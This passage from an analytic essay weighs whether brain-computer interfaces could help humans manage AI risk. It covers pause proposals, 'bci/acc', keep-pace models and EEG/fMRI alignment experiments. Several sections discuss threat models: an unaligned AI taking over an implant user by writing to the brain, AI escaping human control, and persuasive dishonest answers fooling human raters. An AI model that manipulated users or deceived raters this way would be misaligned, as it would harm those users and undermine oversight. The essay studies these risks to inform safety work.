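### A halt long enough to enhance people

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. He thinks it will take "many years of slowdown" to get the risk very low. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants governments to negotiate a long slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

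Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a slowdown. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, after Amodei's first essay President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". A halt of ten years or more is possible, but it isn't a safe assumption.

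Lifland would use the time to learn how to build AI safely. A more radical idea is to use it to make people intelligent enough to solve problems that are too hard for anyone alive today. Yudkowsky once compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a living bird, but he has since come to support this strategy. According to one comment under *We have to Upgrade*, he suggests human enhancement "especially if paired with an actual slowdown".

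That endorses enhancement in general, not brain interfaces in particular. A long halt would weaken the case for interfaces, because their main advantage over genetic methods is speed. Shulman thinks genetic enhancement is relevant only to people betting that AI is decades away, and a halt lasting decades would remove that objection. On Bostrom's figures, the first children selected as embryos would start work in 25 to 35 years. Genetic methods would also act while the brain is still developing, which avoids Shulman's doubt about interfaces for adults.

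How long a halt would have to last for brain interfaces depends on how much AI is still available to help develop them. The most recent estimate for Merge Labs' technology was at least ten years with massive help from AI and thirty without it. If AI stopped improving before it could give that much help, the halt might have to last nearly as long for interfaces as for genetic enhancement.

One former neuroscientist thought it would be easier to delay the loss of control than to speed up enhancement, and suggested several ways to delay it. These included specialized AI systems that detect and shut down unauthorized AGI projects, and better methods for studying dangerous systems in confinement.

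The events of 2026 only partly support the view that delay is easier. Within a few months a slowdown went from a petition to the stated policy of a leading AI company, but the delay so far amounts to weeks. Campaigning for a slowdown could also backfire. Another reader of *We have to Upgrade* had kept quiet about AGI, fearing that publicity would convince the whole world that it was close and that whoever reached it first would be in control.

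The best reason to prefer delay is that even a small amount helps. Alignment researchers can use two extra years before the deadline whatever happens to brain interfaces. But bringing an interface forward by two years does nothing to reduce the risk if it still arrives seven years late.

### Speeding up interfaces

Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who works on AI and blockchains, thinks slowing AI development would fail because a single company or country that refused to join could dominate the rest. He proposes accelerating brain interfaces instead, which he calls "bci/acc". In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*), soon after Noland Arbaugh's operation in early 2024, he put superintelligence three to ten years away, or between 2027 and 2034, and described the situation as a horse race that people are losing.

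McConaghy's plan has to solve three problems: engineering a fast enough link, getting regulators to approve it, and persuading people to want it. Neuralink is tackling them in that order, starting with implants for patients. McConaghy also sees a way to start with the public, using devices that need no surgery:

1. Companies sell headsets or glasses with an application that millions of people want. His favourite example is silent messaging, in which the user composes a text by thought or eye movement and reads the reply on the glasses.
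2. Users want better performance, so companies increase the bandwidth until devices outside the skull reach their limit.
3. Regulators and the public, now used to the technology, accept implants or optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered neurons.
4. Each user's brain works with a computer that starts out weaker than the brain and grows more powerful as the link gets faster. Constant feedback from the brain is supposed to keep the computer's goals in line with the user's.
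5. The computer eventually becomes a thousand times more powerful than the brain, and a dying user can let the biological part go and live on in the machine.

In *bci/acc*, a set of slides about the plan, McConaghy expects the third step to happen in one of two ways: either Western governments will approve the devices because of the danger from AI, or smaller countries will approve them first. He complains that regulators concentrate on whether a device is safe for patients with one ailment and largely ignore the risk to humanity. The risk from AI would be a good reason to accept more dangerous implants if they were likely to reduce it, but the lateness argument denies that they are.

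The plan is most vulnerable at the first step. The host, Jim Rutt, couldn't imagine wearing a large device on his face to send slow text messages when he had a phone. McConaghy agreed that a product would have to be five or ten times better in some important way, but thought silent messaging might be enough for some uses. He may be right to expect that some of the many possible applications will succeed, but people who like sending messages by moving their eyes may not want brain surgery to send them faster.

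McConaghy gave no dates for these steps, but the number of users he wants makes it possible to check the pace. He thinks that at least millions of people need an interface. Going from about a hundred people with implants in 2026 to one million by 2034, the latest date in his range, would take

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings in 8 years, or one about every 7 months.

During 2026, the number of Neuralink participants grew at a rate that would double it roughly every year and a half. Growth could become much faster once companies can sell implants, but a million users would also need a device that improved their thinking, and nobody has one yet.

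Market demand is still an advantage of the plan. One reader of *We have to Upgrade* argued that brain interfaces can earn profits that investors easily understand, and suggested promising in advance to buy successful devices. Few other responses to AI risk could attract money in this way. However, customers pay for what helps them personally, such as regaining speech or controlling a game, which may do little to make people better at handling AI.

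### What AI could do for brain research

Brain-computer interfaces already use neural networks and language models to turn brain signals into speech. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI and the brain, predicts that neural interfacing will be one of the most transformative uses of AI within ten years. But it concentrates on therapeutic uses: restoring communication, giving people who can't move control of their surroundings, and adjusting brain activity in disorders that resist other treatment.

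AI can also help with the research. Kapitonova and Ball (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models*, wanted to use language models to advance work on brain interfaces, and noted that AI systems had already carried out computer science projects and run molecular biology labs. AI is most likely to speed up the steps that are mainly computation, such as decoding signals, designing chips and proteins, and choosing which experiments to run. It might also reduce the work of adapting each device to its user. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, reports that brain patterns differ so much between patients that each one needs custom techniques.

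Other steps would still take time. A surgeon has to operate, the brain has to heal, and researchers have to wait several years to find out whether the implant still works. Nobody has a simulation of the brain good enough to replace that wait. AI could help developers abandon bad designs earlier, so that fewer trials fail, but it can't shorten the time needed to see how long an implant lasts in a patient.

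Suppose an enhancing interface would take thirty years without AI, of which eight go to surgery, recovery and trials. This split is invented for illustration. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the total would be

22 ÷ 10 + 8 ≈ 10 years.

Making the rest a hundred times as fast would save only another two years. The eight-year estimate may also be too low, since the sceptical reader of *We have to Upgrade* allowed 15 years for adaptation and testing alone.

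AI also speeds up AI research, which involves no surgery or healing. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Suppose an interface is 20 years away and the deadline is 8 years away. If AI doubles the pace of research in both fields, they arrive in 10 years and 4 years. The gap shrinks from 12 years to 6, but the order stays the same. AI would reverse the order only if it sped up brain research far more than AI research, and the opposite is more likely because brain research includes fixed steps such as surgery and healing.

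### The circularity objection

Relying on AI to build the interface may also defeat the purpose. If the AI has to be very capable to build it, the deadline may already have passed. If people still have control and can trust that AI to build the interface, they may no longer need the interface to protect them from it. As niplav puts it, using a brain interface to align an AI that is already aligned is "trivial".

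Shulman's comment supports both parts of the objection. He thinks it makes little sense to give an advanced AI access to human brains if people don't trust it, and that an AI trying to help would understand what people wanted through ordinary speech. He adds that such an AI could quickly develop whole brain emulation, a working copy of a person's brain in a computer, which would probably be far more powerful than an interface. If AGI helped make brain interfaces possible, it might therefore make them obsolete at about the same time.

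Rutt raised a related danger with McConaghy, that a hostile superintelligence could use the interface to take over its user. McConaghy replied that the computer would be part of the user, and people can't hack themselves, but he admitted that it might only pretend to be part of them. An untrusted AI would have even more opportunity to take over the user if it had designed the device. McConaghy has little faith in AI as a solution anyway, and on one of his slides he answers the suggestion "Get an AGI to solve it" with a clown emoji.

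The part about capability fails if AI remains useful but limited for long enough. Designing electrodes or decoding brain signals doesn't obviously require a system that can plan for itself or outwit people. In the invented example, AI would have to stay at that stage for about ten years, and longer if people needed time to use what they had gained. This could happen if progress stalled or if governments capped AI at a level that helped with brain research. Governments would have to agree on that level, though, and an AI that is excellent at biology might be dangerous if misused.

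The part about trust is weaker than it looks, because people can trust an AI with one job and not with another. Engineers can test an AI-designed electrode in the laboratory and in animals, even if they don't trust the AI that designed it. They have no comparable way to test whether it is safe to put the same AI in charge of a power grid or an army. Devices that write to the brain are harder to check than electrodes that only record, because a device that subtly changed someone's judgement could also change their opinion of the device.

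An AI could also be trustworthy only for a while. *We have to Upgrade* lists an AGI that is good at science and "aligned long enough to help us" among the ways to make enhancement arrive sooner. Its author expected alignment to be unstable as AI grew more intelligent, so enhanced people would still be needed to deal with later systems. The plan isn't circular, but the AI would have to stay both cooperative and controllable through years of surgery and trials.

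## Whether enhanced people could keep pace with AI

Several writers on AI think that if an interface did arrive in time to give the right people a real mental advantage, they would soon lose it. AI systems keep improving while the brain stays much the same, so enhanced people would also fall behind, just a little later than everyone else. This objection could hold even if all the forecasts about implants turned out to be too pessimistic.

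### From two decades to a few weeks

In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended genetic engineering and direct connections between brains and computers as ways for people to keep up with machines. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil dismissed genetic engineering. He argued that machines would surpass people before the first engineered children grew up, and that a brain built from DNA would be slow in any case, since electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster. He liked the idea of connecting brains to computers, and wanted to do it with nanobots, tiny robots that would enter the brain without surgery, communicate wirelessly with its neurons and add trillions of new connections.

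Even this would keep people level with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. After that, more than 99.999% of the combined mind would be machine, and the biological part would become "pretty trivial". Kurzweil didn't regard this as a defeat, because he saw machine intelligence as derived from human intelligence and the next step in the same civilization's evolution. But it would be a defeat for someone who wants implants so that humans stay in control.

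The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, gives figures that show how small the brain's share could become. He estimates the brain's processing rate as

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 bits per second = 10¹⁶ bits per second.

A handheld computer that stored one bit on every atom would manage about 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as much as the brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AI safe, report that de Garis considered merging pointless because the hybrid would barely differ from a pure AI. He expected such storage by about 2020, and no handheld computer comes close today. But his conclusion hardly depends on that forecast, because an add-on only a thousand times as powerful as the brain would do 99.9% of the hybrid's processing.

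People might still control a combined mind while doing only a small share of its processing, as a driver steers a car while supplying almost none of the force that moves it. *We have to Upgrade* expresses a similar hope, that people might become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small part of the brain involved in fear and other emotions. But a driver can steer because the car has no destination of its own and moves slowly enough for human reactions. If the machine part of a mind took thousands of steps while the biological part took one, the human would approve decisions long after the machine had made them.

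In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) thought that competition would push people to give up even that role. He was writing about uploaded minds, copies of human minds that run on computers, so slow brain cells wouldn't hold them back. He thought they would still do badly in an economy of AIs, because a human mind needs a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane. Moravec compares such a mind to someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

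To save computing power, an uploaded person would first drop the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses. The person would then replace their innermost mental processes with better programs bought from AIs. Each step would make sense on its own, but the final mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) likewise thinks that matching the speed and capacity of machines will probably mean dispensing "with our biological core entirely".

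Moravec's conclusion depends on a free market in which anyone who can't pay for memory and computing time shrinks or disappears. A society could choose other rules. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Moravec himself suggested elsewhere that governments could tax AI-run production to support people for a long time. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that someone would have to enforce such rules against increasingly powerful AIs, and that humans could do this only with the help of safe AIs. People living under these rules would therefore depend on AI alignment, with or without brain implants.

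Shulman gave the shortest estimate in his 2023 comment on *We have to Upgrade*. He wrote that the available enhancements would let people match AGI for a few months at most, and perhaps only for weeks. He expected that by then AI research would be improving AI rapidly while brains stayed about the same, and that a person merged with an AI would "basically" be an AI system.

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." It compares an augmented human to a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology to race a Model T. Such a horse is possible in principle, but nobody could build one as fast as a racing car before racing cars existed, or even around the same time. An implant might let someone control ten computers by thought, but an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

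### How long a fixed advantage lasts

Kurzweil and Shulman disagree by a factor of about a hundred, and neither shows how he reached his estimate. A simple model helps explain the gap. It builds on niplav's argument that a brain interface offers only a constant-factor improvement, which advances in AI eventually cancel.

Suppose an interface multiplies a person's effectiveness by *k*, once, and AI's effectiveness doubles every *d* months. After *t* months, AI has improved by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). The advantage has disappeared when this factor equals *k*, which happens after

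*t* = *d* × log₂(*k*) months.

If the interface doubles a person's effectiveness and AI's effectiveness doubles every four months, the advantage lasts 4 × 1 = 4 months. If the interface makes the person ten times as effective, the advantage lasts 4 × 3.3 ≈ 13 months, which is only about three times as long for five times the enhancement.

| Advantage from the interface | AI doubles every 4 months | AI doubles every 12 months | AI doubles every 24 months |
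|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 3 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 times | 13 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Kurzweil's two decades fit the bottom right corner, where an enormous enhancement competes with AI that doubles at the pace of Moore's law. Shulman's weeks or months fit the top left, where a modest enhancement competes with AI that improves much faster. So the two may disagree more about the size of the enhancement and the speed of AI than about the basic argument.

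On this model, giving everyone an interface shifts the balance between people and AI as much as delaying AI by *t* months. Doubling people's effectiveness would be equivalent to a four-month delay. Lifland estimated that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days after each training run would delay very capable AI by about as much, without requiring brain surgery. The waiting period compares even better if only a few people have implants, because a delay gives everyone extra time.

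These figures depend on AI "doubling" every four months, but there is no agreed measure of intelligence by which it could be said to double. Researchers measure narrower things, such as the length of coding task an AI can complete or how much faster engineers work with its help. An AI that completes tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, and no test could show, in the same units, that an implant had made someone ten times as effective. The four-month figure is an illustration, but it isn't far-fetched, since Kokotajlo's forecast of automated coding assumes that the speed-up engineers get from AI grows at nearly that rate.

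The model also assumes that AI progress is steady and equal in every kind of work. If progress stalled while enhanced people were still ahead, they would stay ahead until it resumed. If AI improved quickly at programming but slowly at choosing research questions, enhanced people would lose their lead in programming much sooner. Some problems may also require a minimum level of insight. Doubling the speed of someone below that level wouldn't help, while a slightly more insightful person might find the answer in an afternoon.

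A more serious omission is that enhanced people would use AI themselves. One reply to *We have to Upgrade* links to an account that divides AI progress in each field into three periods. At first people outperform AI, then people working with AI outperform AI alone, and finally AI does better without them. During the second period, every improvement in AI also makes the enhanced person more effective, so the advantage wouldn't shrink as the formula predicts.

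niplav explains why this period ends. While the AI is weaker than its user, the AI limits what the pair can do. Once it surpasses the user in most of the skills a task requires, the human becomes the limit. The human thinks more slowly, and the AI may come to rely on concepts so unfamiliar that someone has to translate them. If a tenth of the work still has to pass through a biological brain at its normal speed, the pair can never work more than ten times as fast as the person alone, even if the AI does the other nine tenths instantly. An AI that needs no human approval has no such ceiling.

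### A brain extension that grows

The constant-factor argument treats an implant as a single upgrade, but Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe an enhancement that could keep growing. Their "exocortex" is an artificial extension of the brain that would integrate with it as closely as the brain's own parts do with one another. In a footnote, they suggest continually adding new areas ready to specialize in new tasks.

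They base the idea on evidence that most of the cortex runs variations of one general algorithm. When experimenters rerouted signals from young animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part developed visual representations. Adults can adapt to some extent too. People who receive images as patterns of touch on the tongue first feel a tickle and later something like sight. If the cortex can learn to use almost any structured input, it might learn to use a connected artificial system that runs the same algorithm.

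Sotala and Valpola's other main evidence comes from patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Each hemisphere has its own knowledge and attention, as if there were two minds. Connecting a brain to an exocortex might do the reverse and create a single mind. The areas of a normal cortex determine what gets attention by supporting or suppressing one another's interpretations, and a well-designed exocortex could take part in the same process.

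The earlier formula is easy to adapt to this case. If the user's effectiveness also doubles, every *e* months, the advantage lasts

*t* = log₂(*k*) ÷ (1/*d* − 1/*e*) months.

If AI doubles every 4 months and the user every 8, a twofold advantage lasts 8 months, compared with 4 if the user did not improve. A tenfold advantage lasts about 27 months instead of 13. If the user improved as fast as the AI, the advantage would never expire.

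Enhanced people would find it extremely difficult to keep pace with AI. About 200 to 250 million fibres join the brain's two hemispheres, and Sotala and Valpola think that merging two minds would probably take at least millions of connections. They wrote that the question was "merely one of scaling up and improving current techniques", but scaling up has been slow. The extension could grow like any other computer, but its link to the brain would have to pass through living tissue.

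The proposal also relies on a good understanding of how the cortex works, which could help AI at least as much and so leave people less time to keep up. Anyone who could build an artificial cortex could also run one without a person attached, much as Bostrom argued about his whole-brain prosthesis. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that even a half-understood account of how brains store information might inspire AI researchers before biologists had finished using it.

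De Garis's arithmetic also applies to an extension that grows. If it began as powerful as the brain and doubled in power every eight months, it would be about a thousand times as powerful as the brain in less than seven years. Sotala and Valpola accept this. They expect a person's mind to move gradually into the exocortex as the brain ages and dies, until the person exists only there. If the extension learned everything it knows as part of that person, it isn't obvious that anything has been lost.

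Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar reply to Kurzweil and de Garis. They think the answer depends on how people extend their brains. An extension with the same basic architecture as the brain might leave its user roughly human, with the same values as before. Programs very unlike a brain could change how the original brain works and lead to "cyborg values", a term they take from the engineer Kevin Warwick. But an extension that has to work like a brain can't use every shortcut open to an AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy also expect the biological component to slow down anyone who still has one, so they prefer full uploading, though they think AIs would eventually outperform uploads too. At most, an exocortex would postpone Moravec's choice between falling behind and ceasing to be human.

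### Better decisions while they count

People decide whether and how to build AI, so they may not need to keep pace with it indefinitely. Shulman thinks any benefit from enhancement has to come mainly from "better initial decisions, like successfully aligning early AGI". If the first very capable systems did what people intended, they could help to control or align their successors, and humans would no longer need to be smarter than the AI. *If Anyone Builds It* takes a similar view, calling the effort to keep up with AI "doomed" but still favouring augmentation because smarter humans might help to find a way out of the danger.

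Work done during a temporary lead remains useful after the lead is gone. In the model, someone whose effectiveness doubles for four months does four extra months of work. Someone who is ten times as effective for 13 months does nine extra months of work in each of them, or about ten years in total. For a hundred alignment researchers, that comes to

100 × 4 months ≈ 33 researcher-years, or 100 × 10 years = 1,000 researcher-years.

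A thousand researcher-years could be very valuable, though experiments that take a fixed amount of time would reduce the gain. The 33 researcher-years from a twofold enhancement would matter less, and hiring more researchers might achieve as much.

More intelligence might not lead to better decisions. niplav observes that many of the people building dangerous AI are already very intelligent, so what they lack may be something closer to wisdom. If so, an implant that raised only intelligence would help them build it faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy also note that better problem-solvers find it easier to create dangerous technologies, and suggest that people might need to combine cognitive enhancement with "moral enhancement", the use of technology to improve people's motives, though nobody knows how to do that with electrodes. But niplav also considers that wisdom may not be a separate trait,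 and that people may come to worry about AI mainly by encountering the right arguments and thinking them through, in which case greater intelligence would help.

Relying on early decisions also means the interface has to arrive sooner. An interface meant to keep people competitive could still be useful after AGI, but one meant to help align the first AGI has to reach researchers well before it. That plan needs far fewer users, which makes an early arrival easier, but interfaces are less likely to be ready by the earlier deadline.

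### An aligned AI to merge with

Even if an interface arrived tomorrow and never became obsolete, people who want to merge with AI, rather than just become more intelligent, would still need an AI to merge with. A comment under niplav's essay quotes Shulman's view that creating aligned AGI through a brain interface is "quite dubious". He argues that the plan requires an aligned AGI at the other end of the link "and so is superfluous", and that an aligned AGI could provide the interface later if people still wanted one.

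If the AI isn't aligned, merging could make matters worse. People have long had to resist manipulation through speech, but as niplav points out, the brain doesn't seem designed to withstand an attack on its neurons. An AI that could write to even a few brain regions might gain influence over its user. A read-only link would prevent this, but the AI could still use it to learn how people think.

Shulman's objection doesn't depend on dates. Delaying AI by fifty years would answer the lateness argument, but people would still have nothing safe to merge with unless someone used those years to solve alignment. If someone did solve it, interfaces could arrive decades after AGI without the wait endangering anyone. Shulman's objection also differs from the circularity objection, which is about whether people can trust an AI to build the interface.

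The problem doesn't apply to every form of enhancement. An implant that improves memory contains no agent whose goals could conflict with its owner's. An exocortex might also avoid the problem if it learned its values from the brain it was part of rather than starting with its own. Its designers would have to be sure that it did, and that those values stayed the same as it grew to a thousand times the size of the brain. That is also an alignment problem, perhaps no easier than the original.

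Musk could also reply that alignment doesn't determine who benefits. An AI that perfectly obeyed one company would be aligned with the company's owners but dangerous to everyone else, whereas billions of people merged with AIs could keep one another in check. But people could do much of that without merging, using AI on their phones, and a company that refused to share its AI through a phone would have no more reason to share it through an implant.

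## Uses of brain interfaces that might need less time

The lateness argument concerns enhancement and merging, which both need devices that nobody has built. Alignment aid, the third of Long's categories, may need only a device that reads from the brain, and researchers already have several that work from outside the skull. EEG picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp, fMRI uses a large scanner to track blood flow in the brain, and fNIRS does something similar by shining infrared light through the forehead.

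For these uses, the arrival date *A* has already passed. Whether they come in time to reduce AI risk depends on *W*, the time researchers need to collect brain data, show that it makes AI safer and persuade AI companies to use it.

### What Long proposed

Long developed most of his 2021 proposals in conversation with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Many alignment methods have to teach an AI how people think or what they value, mainly from what people write. Long thought that someone answering questions at a computer for half an hour would produce far more data with a brain recorder on. The data might also be better, because a model trained only to produce the same sentences as a person may do so using concepts no human has. Recordings might push it to process the sentences as a person would.

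He applied this to three kinds of training. In imitative amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI model. Developers train the model to imitate the person's answers, give the person copies of the improved model, and repeat. Long suggested recording the person's brain activity while they answer. The model would then learn to predict both the answers and part of the recording. Alternatively, it could receive the recording as an extra input and predict only the answers, though Hubinger thought this would be awkward to set up. Presumably the finished model would also have to work without a person supplying recordings.

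Recordings could also supplement ratings. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. In approval-based amplification, the model learns to give answers that a person, helped by AI, would approve of. Usually the person's verdict is a simple yes or no. Long's version has more steps:

1. Researchers show the person material that provokes known reactions and ask what they feel, so that software can learn which brain signals go with which reaction.
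2. The person reads the AI's answers while the device records.
3. The software turns the recording into scores, perhaps for approval, disgust, amusement and excitement separately.
4. Developers train the AI to earn good scores.

A person's brain may react to an answer in fifteen ways, and few people could rate the answer on that many scales at once. But some of the relevant structures are deep in the brain, where devices outside the skull work badly. Long himself wasn't sure that brain signals would work better than a rating from 1 to 10.

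His last proposal was value learning, in which an AI works out what people want from how they behave. Many sets of values can explain the same behaviour. For example, a man may give to charity because he cares about the recipients or because he cares about his reputation. Brain data might rule out some of the explanations, even if nobody could read values directly from the brain.

Donoso (2026) expresses the general idea in symbols in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. A person's brain activity is *B*(*t*), their observable actions are *A*(*t*), and the part of the brain activity that a device records is *B\**(*t*). Actions come from the brain, so *B* contains everything needed to produce *A*. Recordings are worth having if *B\** includes something useful that is missing from *A*. Donoso expects this to be true and proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain" to exploit it,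 but the paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

### Steering AI with brain signals

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of brain signals as ratings. Ten healthy volunteers wore 64-electrode EEG caps and each judged 130 pictures that an AI had made from written prompts, pressing a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". Software learned to predict each answer from two seconds of brain activity ending just before the press, and was right 80.68% of the time.

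Zhang and colleagues then used the software to steer image models. If it classified the viewer as dissatisfied, a second AI model criticized the picture and rewrote the prompt, and the image model generated a new picture. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of pictures that satisfied viewers rose from 65% to 92%.

That comparison is with the first picture, so it includes any gain from extra attempts. A generator that satisfies people 65% of the time would satisfy them within two independent attempts 88% of the time, and within three 96% of the time, as long as someone told it when to stop, which they could do with a button. The EEG signal also contained no information about what was wrong with a picture, so any improvement in the prompts came from the second AI. The experiment needed a comparison in which viewers pressed a button, and another in which the AI revised every picture without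 feedback.

The accuracy figure also makes it possible to attempt an estimate that Hubinger had asked for, of how much meaningful data a brain recorder adds. If the software is equally likely to err in either direction, each judgement carries

1 + 0.807 × log₂(0.807) + 0.193 × log₂(0.193) ≈ 0.29 bits.

A reliable button press carries one bit, and a rating from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3. With one judgement every two seconds, at 0.29 bits each, half an hour of EEG would yield about 260 bits (900 × 0.29). Someone typing at 10 bits per second would produce 18,000 bits in the same time.

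Zhang and colleagues also left out trials in which a volunteer changed their mind between two ratings of the same picture. This makes sense for training the software, but it removes the doubtful cases, where alignment researchers would most like to know what a person thinks. The system is more clearly useful for people who can't press a button, whom it was meant to help.

Brain signals have the advantage of requiring no effort from the user. Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for a device that reads a person's mental state from outside the head while they do something else. In *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, a podcast episode from the Foresight Institute, a research non-profit, he argues that such continuous feedback could greatly improve on ratings and may be the most concrete path to solving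 alignment. Germany's cybersecurity agency has invested €30 million in research on passive interfaces. Zander co-founded a company in the field, so he has an interest in promoting this view, but he is right that getting 260 bits from someone who was reading anyway is better than getting none.

Two other experiments used brain signals to assess an AI's actions. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people with fNIRS while they watched or controlled an AI agent in simple tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or playing Flappy Bird. Their software distinguished good play from bad, scoring about 77% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Most of their models performed poorly on new people and new tasks, and the researchers had not yet used the signal to train an agent.

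*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used the EEG signal that appears when a person notices an error as an extra reward for a robot arm learning to reach around obstacles. The arm learned faster than it did with a reward for success alone.

In both cases a computer could already score the task. Santaniello and colleagues produced their labels by comparing each action with those of ten near-perfect players. Alignment researchers need feedback on behaviour that no computer can score, such as whether a long and persuasive answer is honest. If the answer fools the person reading it, their brain signals will show approval too.

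### Training AI on brain scans

Long also hoped that brain recordings would teach a model to think more like a person. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, lists fine-tuning on brain data as one of several options. It proposes recording people's brain activity for at least ten hours each while they play games that involve cooperation and moral choices, such as Diplomacy.

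Mineault and colleagues use 10 bits per second as the benchmark for a recording method, the same rate that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour. They think implanted electrodes, electrodes on the brain's surface, fMRI and ultrasound could conceivably reach it. But fMRI is too expensive to use on a large scale, both kinds of electrode require surgery, and ultrasound is still in development. This partly restores the lateness argument, because although researchers can start now with EEG and fMRI, the data that would make the idea work on a large scale may have to wait for better devices. The wait should be much shorter than for enhancement, since patients already have implants that read from the brain.

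In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to value learning. They used fMRI scans from an earlier study, in which people read short scenarios and rated how wrong someone's action was. They trained four language models on written moral questions, the scans, or both, in 450 runs.

Adding the scans did not consistently improve results. One model averaged 80.6% on a test of common-sense morality with the scans and 79.0% without them, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Another model did worse with the scans. Training on scans also did not make the models' internal activity significantly more like the brain's. For the largest model, the correlation used to measure this was 0.271 before training and 0.273 after training on both kinds of data.

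This is the nearest thing to a direct test of the idea, and it failed, but it is only weak evidence that the idea can't work. The largest model had 864 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Karpov and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of data about moral reasoning.

Speech models have given better results. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained models to predict the fMRI scans of three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The models got better at tasks involving the sounds of speech. With enough scans, they matched a version trained on the internal activity of Llama 2, an ordinary text model. The scans were useful, but the researchers could get as much from a text model without a scanner.

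*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, found gains on every task except emotion recognition, where one family of models improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Of the tasks tested, emotion recognition is arguably the closest to what people value.

| Experiment | Brain signal | Result | A cheaper alternative |
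|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov and colleagues | fMRI during moral judgements | No consistent gain in accuracy | Written moral questions did as well |
| Moussa and Toneva | fMRI of three listeners | Better at speech tasks | A text model's internal activity did as well |
| Santaniello and colleagues | fNIRS of 25 people | Told good play from bad with a score of about 77% | The computer could already score the play |
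| Zhang and colleagues | EEG of ten people | Predicted satisfaction with 81% accuracy | A button press, which the software was trained to predict |

Bostrom asked whether rats with a brain implant would still have needed it if they had had pen and paper. Brain data similarly competes with what people can say, type or click. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest that the results have been modest because most large sets of brain recordings cover vision and language, at which AI is already very good. They expect recordings to be most useful for abilities that leave few traces in behaviour, such as monitoring one's own thinking or understanding other people, but nobody has collected such recordings on a large scale.

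Even the existing datasets are small. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses two of the largest public datasets by amount of data per person. One of them has about 40 minutes of recording for each participant, or 1,211 images taken two seconds apart.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* also recommends cheaper ways to observe thinking, including tracking people's eyes and asking them to think aloud as they solve a problem. Long had also mentioned facial expressions, pupil size, heart rate and sweat. Someone who wants richer data about people could try all of these before turning to brain interfaces.

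If brain recordings did teach AI systems what text can't, they would probably also make those systems more capable. Greater capability is the main aim of *Cognitive Dark Matter*, and Donoso discusses what brain data could do for AGI and superintelligence. Using recordings to help with alignment could therefore bring the deadline forward.

### A workshop's ranking

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to consider how neurotechnology could help with alignment. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, they sorted their ideas into six clusters:

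| Cluster | Example |
|---|---|
| Extracting human knowledge | Use a large set of brain recordings to map human values for an AI |
| Enhancing humans | Link the brains of alignment researchers so they cooperate better |
| Understanding how people form values | Find brain structures behind moral reasoning and build them into AI |
| Cyborgism, combining human and AI thinking | Guide a model with recordings of people thinking about good things |
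| Whole brain emulation | Have a team of uploaded people work on alignment |
| Creating a reward signal | Train an AI on people's reactions to actions it might take |

The participants then split into groups, and each group ranked the clusters by one criterion: how long the technology would take, how much it would cost, how feasible it was, or how much it would help alignment if it worked. The approaches they rated most helpful were also the ones they rated slowest and least feasible. The exception was cyborgism, which they expected to be slow and difficult without helping much.

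If that pattern is real, the lateness argument also applies to using brain interfaces to help with alignment, because anything ready in time would do little good. But the ranking is weak evidence. Participants chose which group to join and nobody chose cost, so the organisers quickly ranked the clusters by cost themselves and advised readers to be cautious about the result. If the 16 participants divided evenly among the other criteria, each of those rankings reflects the opinions of about five people.

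It is also hard to find a trend with only six clusters. A correlation between two rankings of six items must be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Rankings also give only an order, not dates that can be compared with the deadline.

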